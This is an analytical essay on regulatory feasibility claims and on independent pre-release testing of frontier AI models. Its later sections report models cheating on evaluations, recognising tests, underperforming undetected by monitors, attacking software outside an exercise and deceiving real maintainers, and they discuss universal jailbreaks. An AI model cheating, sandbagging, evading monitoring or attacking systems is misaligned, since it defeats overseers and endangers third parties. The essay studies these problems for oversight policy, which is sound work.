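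The appeals court in Washington addressed whose capability determines feasibility in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about a limit on lead in workplace air. Under the ruling, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm in an industry can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. It must also show that the cost is unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, though some weak firms may fail.

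Once OSHA has shown this for the whole industry, the law presumes that the limit is feasible. A company that OSHA later cites for a violation can still argue that its own plant is an exception, but it has to prove it.

Under such a test, a regulator would have to show that a typical developer of image generators could build a stronger watermark for most kinds of picture, without having to prove that the image company in particular could. The company would then have to prove what was special about its own system. The European Commission views feasibility as an objective notion, and this test fits that view better than leaving each developer to explain itself from scratch.

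The test also doesn't require companies to match the best performer. For yarn factories, some parties wanted a cotton dust limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre, which a few plants had reached in some operations. OSHA chose 200 because it had no evidence that most plants could reach the lower figure in most operations most of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment found that later research generally supported OSHA's judgement. A rival's better watermark would therefore be good evidence against the image company, but might not justify a rule for every company.

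The lead standard turned out worse. OSHA had cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and a badly divided court accepted that ten industries could comply. One was secondary smelting, which recovers lead from scrap such as old car batteries. OSHA expected smelters to rebuild their plants within five years, partly with new technology. The only American smelter to use the most promising new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and in 1994 most smelters still exceeded even the old limit of 200.

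The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the collapse in the price of lead and OSHA's lenient enforcement of the rule as well as engineering. Workers also had much less lead in their blood than before, thanks to respirators, better hygiene and less lead in the wider environment. But a forecast about a typical firm can pass careful court review and still be wrong.

### Making the company prove its objection

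American telecoms law favours the regulator more. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to connect competitors to their networks at any technically feasible point. Much like a developer judging its own safeguards, those companies knew their networks best and gained from refusing connections.

The Federal Communications Commission defined the phrase in a regulation, 47 CFR 51.5. A connection counts as technically feasible unless technical or operational concerns prevent it. The definition then rules out most of the usual excuses:

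- Economic, accounting and billing concerns do not count. Lack of space counts only if the company has no possibility of expanding.
- A connection is not infeasible merely because the company must modify its equipment to provide it.
- A company that says a connection would make its network less reliable must prove specific and significant harm to a state commission, by clear and convincing evidence.

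"Clear and convincing" is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. In a companion rule, 51.305, the Commission required any company that refuses a connection to prove that the connection is infeasible. Under that rule, a successful connection at a similar point in a similar network is substantial evidence that the requested one is feasible.

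In the watermark dispute, such a definition would settle several of the questions that Article 50(2) leaves open. The company could not use the need to change its architecture as an excuse. If a rival with a similar model had a stronger watermark, that would count heavily against the company. The company would also have to prove, with examples and figures, that a heavier pattern spoils its pictures. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the authority would have to prove the infringement before fining the company.

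The telecoms rule had two advantages that an AI rule would lack. Engineers had connected telephone networks for decades, so requests seldom raised new questions. The requests also came from rival telephone companies, which had their own engineers and a commercial reason to contest a refusal. Few people who see an unmarked picture have that expertise or incentive. A regulator would have to contest claims of infeasibility itself, or let researchers and rival developers do so.

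Shifting the burden of proof to the developer can also cause true claims of infeasibility to be rejected, because a developer cannot prove that no better method exists. Under a fair rule, the developer would only have to show that the known methods fail and that it made a reasonable search for others.

### Scanning private messages

The closest software case, section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, is still unresolved. It lets the regulator Ofcom order a messaging service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom can instead order the service to use its best endeavours to develop or obtain such technology, which is a technology-forcing duty that requires effort but not success.

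WhatsApp and Signal objected that they could not comply without breaking end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. Signal said it would rather leave the country. In September 2023 a government minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The Act includes the accuracy requirement but not the feasibility qualifier, which rests on the minister's statement and on Ofcom's duty to issue a notice only where it is necessary and proportionate.

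The companies' claim combines several questions. Software can scan a picture on the user's phone before the phone encrypts it, and Apple designed such a system in 2021. Researchers soon produced harmless pictures that its matching software confused with others, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Such scanning is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it can be accurate and secure enough to preserve what people use encrypted messaging for. On a service that carries a billion pictures a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag a million innocent pictures daily, and what rate is acceptable is a political question.

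Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert it appoints. The company pays the expert and must give whatever help the expert reasonably needs. The report advises Ofcom on whether to issue the notice and what to require. This comes close to what supporters of independent verification want for claims of infeasibility. Unlike a manufacturer, which chooses its notified body, the company does not choose the expert.

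The procedure has not been used. Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025. By the end of 2025 the government had not approved any standards, so no technology could be accredited and Ofcom could not order a service to use accredited technology. By then the companies' claim had delayed the duty for more than two years, without an expert report on any of their services.

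| Case | Claim of infeasibility | Main evidence | Who had to prove what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Plants cannot reach 1 ppm by engineering | Consultant's study; recent falls in exposure | OSHA had to support its rule with substantial evidence | Compliance in 18 months at about a quarter of the estimated cost |
| Car emissions, 1973 | No technology for 1975 models | 500 test cars; National Academy of Sciences | Companies produced data; the EPA had to justify its prediction | Suspension; full limits in 1980 and 1981 |
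| Cellulosic biofuel, 2012 | The fuel will not exist | Producers' plans; two years without production | Refiners had to show that the EPA acted unlawfully | About 20,000 gallons against 8.65 million projected |
| Lead smelting, 1978 | Smelters cannot reach 50 micrograms by engineering | Expected new processes | OSHA for the typical firm, then each company for itself | Most smelters still above 200 in 1994 |
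| Message scanning, UK | Scanning destroys encryption | No skilled-person report yet | Ofcom must find a notice necessary and proportionate | No accuracy standards by the end of 2025 |

### Which claims people remember

The vinyl chloride case is famous because the industry was so wrong. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* is part of an online archive of industry warnings that later proved false, so nobody could use the archive to work out how often such warnings were true.

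The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with results for eight OSHA rules. Industry had argued that complying with six of them would be unworkable. It was wrong about five, and the outcome for the sixth, lead, was unclear. OSHA judged technical feasibility correctly for all seven rules other than lead.

These eight are not a fair sample either. The researchers included vinyl chloride and two others because published studies already existed, and three more because the rules were controversial or prominent. They picked only two roughly at random, and the industry had not claimed that compliance was unworkable in either case. The researchers argue that this selection strengthens their result because it favours rules that people expected to be expensive and difficult. That is reasonable for judging whether OSHA's rules ruined industries, but the sample doesn't show how often companies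 are right when they say "infeasible".

A larger gap concerns the claims regulators accepted. If OSHA believed an industry and set a lenient limit, usually no one found out whether a stricter one was possible. If a claim was so convincing that OSHA never proposed a rule, there was no case to study. The first omission probably excludes false claims and the second probably excludes true ones, so the studied cases could understate or overstate how often such claims were false.

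Regulators also have biases. OSHA faced a heavy burden of proof and expected companies to challenge its rules in court, so it was cautious about what it demanded and based its forecasts on conventional equipment that it could easily defend. Companies then often found something cheaper. Textile manufacturers spent $82.8 million a year on the cotton dust rule, against OSHA's forecast of $280.3 million, because they were modernising their factories anyway. Metal foundries cut formaldehyde for about half of what OSHA expected, mostly by switching to different resins.

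In these cases, the regulator judged feasibility best when companies could mostly combine existing methods, as with vinyl chloride, and worst when it relied on something nobody had yet operated at scale, such as the new smelting process or the biofuel plants. An AI developer's claim that a safeguard is infeasible is therefore less credible if the safeguard combines known parts than if someone would first have to invent it.

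One of the two randomly chosen rules, issued by OSHA in 1988, allowed factories to run metal presses triggered by an electronic sensor if an independent body certified the installation and checked it periodically. Similar presses had raised productivity in Western Europe, and OSHA expected many American factories to adopt them, but almost none had by 1994. No certifier would take the work, because the risk of expensive lawsuits outweighed the likely earnings. A law that requires outside approval before an AI product's release could fail in the same way if evaluators faced open-ended liability, though that failure would keep AI products off the market.

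### What is different about AI

OSHA gave vinyl chloride plants up to seven years to comply and lead smelters five. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. This makes technology-forcing more attractive, since a developer can build a safeguard into the next model without rebuilding a plant. But evidence of feasibility also goes out of date quickly. A regulator that spent two years proving that a filter was feasible for one model would still have to show that it worked on the current one.

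The typical-firm test works only if there are enough firms for one to be typical. When OSHA set the vinyl chloride limit, 21 companies ran 37 PVC plants in the United States. There are also enough image generators for such a comparison, as the 2025 survey of 50 systems showed. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in size, methods and whether they publish their weights. One developer's decision can therefore change what is typical, which makes the test as circular as the Commission's definition of the state of the art.

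The older cases also had agreed units. Companies and regulators argued over whether a plant could reach 1 ppm, but a meter could show whether it had. No comparable unit exists for how well a model refuses dangerous requests. A gas also leaks the same way whatever ventilation a factory installs, while people who attack a refusal filter change their methods when the developer improves it. A safeguard that met its target at release may therefore miss it a month later.

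Weak measurement can lower the legal standard even when everybody is honest. In 1984 OSHA limited ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, to 1 ppm. NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm, and OSHA acknowledged that 1 ppm left a significant risk. It went no lower because instruments could not reliably measure lower concentrations. Within about three years scientists had developed instruments that could, but the limit stayed at 1 ppm. If a law requires of developers only what current tests can verify, the quality of those tests will similarly limit the safeguards it can require for frontier models.

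## Whether evaluators can test frontier models well enough before release

Evaluators of frontier models mostly study what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To measure this before release, they need valid methods, enough access, enough time and the independence to publish unwelcome results. Outside evaluators had trouble with all four in 2026, but they also found behaviour that a developer's own test had not shown.

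### Models that cheat in tests

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

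Sol often broke the rules to get its answer. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected result. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, so its estimate depends on how it scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
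| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may make the model look too weak, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

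The evaluation was still of some use. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. But its own measurement had failed, so it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that the developer, OpenAI, had shared.

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of the tests. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes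 a capability result, which slows its work.

Even when a model does not deliberately underperform, a failed test is hard to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more computing power. AISI has found that its measurements of capability change when it raises the limit on computing power. It is therefore easier for an evaluator to prove that a model can do something than to prove that it can't.

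AISI's newest test went wrong in the other direction. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). In the results AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

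These results do not prove that either model could break into any well-defended company. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes. But both models passed every time, so the test cannot show how much more they could do, and AISI calls the results a minimum.

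### What each level of access allows

The simplest form of access is a user account, which lets an evaluator send a model forbidden requests and count how often it gives useful help. This tests the product people will get, but it doesn't show whether a low count is due to a good filter or the model's lack of knowledge.

If the developer switches the safeguards off, the evaluator can tell whether a model is safe because of them or because it lacks dangerous knowledge. Suppose, in an invented test, that a model gives dangerous help with 60 of 100 requests without its filter and with 3 when the filter is on. The filter has stopped 57 of the 60, or 95%. If the model gives dangerous help with only 3 requests even without the filter, the filter has no measurable effect. The model is then safe only because it lacks the knowledge to help, which the next version may have.

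OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of Sol and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR worked through an API, which sends requests to a model on the developer's computers, so it could question the model but not examine the weights.

Evaluators cannot always read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning when testing it but had not been able to read that of another model, Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

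An evaluator who has a model's weights can train a copy further and see whether a safeguard survives. In October, AISI reported on protein models whose weights anyone can download, and found that filtering their training data was an effective safeguard but not necessarily a durable one once somebody trains the model further. An evaluator with only a user account could not have found that out.

Internal records also matter for judging whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. METR worries that this may happen as developers keep training and monitoring their models. It says an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

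| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| User account | How often the product fails against the attacks tried | Whether the filter or the model's ignorance prevents harm |
| Safeguards off | Much of what the model can do, and how much the filter blocks | Why the model acted as it did |
| Written reasoning | Sometimes, whether the model recognised the test or knew it was breaking a rule | Whatever the model did not write down |
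| Weights | Whether safeguards survive further training | What the developer tried and abandoned |
| Internal records and staff | How the developer trained and monitored the model, and which alternatives it rejected | Whether a method that nobody tried would work |

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. A good result then shows that the model can behave well, but it is weaker evidence that the model usually does. An announced restaurant inspection has the same problem, because staff can clean the kitchen beforehand.

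Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

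A worst case shows why. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let a be the share of test runs in which it does so, and r the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Then

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If a is 0.5, an observed rate of 0.17% means 0.34% in ordinary use, which is still low. If a is 0.99, the same observed rate means 17%. Evaluators can only count the runs in which the model writes down its suspicion, so the true value of a may be much higher than their figure. Apollo's results neither show nor rule out that Astra behaves like this.

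OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by taking 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and having each model continue them with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that test awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but the check misses any awareness that the models did not put into words.

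In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones.

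OpenAI also found that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and that it has better control over what it writes. When researchers told it to underperform in a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

In June METR had warned about roughly this combination. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Less than three months later OpenAI released a model that misbehaved less in most of its tests and was harder to monitor. Better training may well explain the improvement, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection. But with present methods an outsider can hardly tell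 whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

### What outsiders added after the Hugging Face break-in

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July break-in.

OpenAI then built a test to see whether Astra would do something similar. It chose very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. AISI based its test on real cases in which models had attacked public software projects. It gave the model a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model could reach, so no real system was at risk. Both organisations ran their tests without the usual cyber safeguards.

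| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% of runs | None |
| AISI: completed attack on software outside the exercise | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in the first test and more dangerous in the second. Both results can be right because the tests used different situations. OpenAI warned that its test gave limited evidence about other tasks, but a regulator who saw only OpenAI's test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the situation AISI chose.

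Astra's results also depended heavily on its instructions. OpenAI's system card, which appeared before AISI's report, gives a lower count of 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs. Clearer instructions are a safeguard that is very easy to add, but they help only where somebody thinks to write them.

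AISI regards the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these results. Astra sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation and may have attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, so this awareness can make a bad result as hard to interpret as a good one.

### Tests that caused harm

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, which was common practice. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

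The agent had reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Its apparent belief that this was only a test is therefore not very reassuring.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

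An outside partner built cybersecurity tests for Anthropic in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it real internet access. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic later attributed four incidents to this partner's tests. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

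An outside verifier can therefore create risk, but so can the developer, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Both need containment that works even if the model misbehaves.

AISI has drawn that conclusion and now requires a justification for internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that its tasks can be solved as intended, and it planned to have METR review the incident. Internet access was off when AISI ran Zero Energy later in the year, but another configuration error gave the models their head start.

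### How long a test takes

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Whether three days is enough depends partly on how strong a model's safeguards are. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way round a model's safety rules) for an earlier model and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

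If the next improvement were as large, a search that now takes six hours would take 240 hours, or ten days without a break. A three-day test would probably find nothing, the same result a perfect filter would produce. Evaluators therefore learn less from a fixed testing period as safeguards improve.

Running a test can be cheap. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price of $168 per run that Help Net Security gives. But building the network took five months, and it is already too easy for two models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model but published its findings only about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

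A staged release can give evaluators some extra time before a model is widely available. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Evaluators could test a model during such a period, provided that the developer is willing to change its plans if they find a problem.

### Payment, publication and staff

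METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

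Being paid by developers puts a subtler pressure on evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, who says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for a rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic also supports.

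Paying evaluators from a common pool would end their reliance on developers' fees, but they would still fear losing access unless they had a legal right to it. AISI is a government body and does not rely on such fees, yet it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end it.

In a letter this autumn, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for full editorial control and disclosure of conflicts of interest. They also asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff. The disagreement between AISI's test and OpenAI's is a good argument for having several groups.

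Developers choose which findings to emphasise. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra cited the test in which the model never attacked the wrong target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement left out the less flattering outside findings. OpenAI published those in the much longer system card, but most people read only the announcement.

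On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with a right to publish most of what they find. They could follow a model throughout training instead of first seeing it three days before the end. On the four-level scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, this would be a move from time-limited audits towards continuous verification.

So far, mostly pledges, bills and advice have followed. Other chief executives also committed to independent evaluation. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which according to Rubio-Licht would make embedded evaluators compulsory. California's governor asked experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit. An embedded evaluator publishing a finding that delayed a profitable release would be a better sign of independence than any of these.

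Evaluators also have to recruit from the same small group of people as developers. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not have. Of the 18 writers and advisers whom Ziosi and her co-authors list in the Carnegie report on verification, one has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. The sample is tiny and the moves imply nothing improper, but they show that developers hire people who understand verification.

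Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models. That would ease the shortage of qualified evaluators, since rivals have the staff and know what good safeguards look like. Rivals would also have an interest in finding faults, which may lead to better testing than an evaluator's interest in being invited back. But few developers would willingly show a competitor how their filters work.

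### What would show that no better safeguard was available

As with watermarks, measuring the existing safeguard does not show whether a better one was available. An evaluator might establish that a filter stops 95% of attacks and still not know whether 99% was possible.

An evaluator can most easily start by comparing developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. AISI could bypass the safeguards on every system it tested, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* says that protection measures varied "wildly". If one developer's filter fails within minutes and a rival's resists for hours, the weaker filter needs an explanation, provided that the two models are about equally dangerous. An evaluator can check this by testing both models with the safeguards off.

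A trial inside the developer's own system avoids the dispute about architecture. OpenAI ran such a trial by giving its models a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. In simulated office tasks designed to be tricky, one model, Sol, caused unintended outcomes 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. A developer that left the policy out could not credibly claim that 18.8% was the best it could do. The policy made little difference for another model, Astra, lowering the rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

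To assess methods that the developer tried and dropped, the evaluator would still need the developer's records and help from its engineers. Cost figures would show whether the obstacle was technical at all. For example, OpenAI now monitors all the work in which customers let Astra use tools, and says this takes significant computing power. A rival could hardly claim that such monitoring is technically infeasible, though it might argue that the expense is disproportionate.

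Sometimes even the developer does not know what was feasible. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra controls its written reasoning so much better than earlier models, and whether future training can reverse this. If the AI Office asked whether OpenAI could have made a version of Astra that was easier to monitor, OpenAI could not honestly say yes or no. To find out, someone would have to train a comparable model differently, and only a few companies can do that. An evaluator with full access could at least check how hard OpenAI had looked for an answer.
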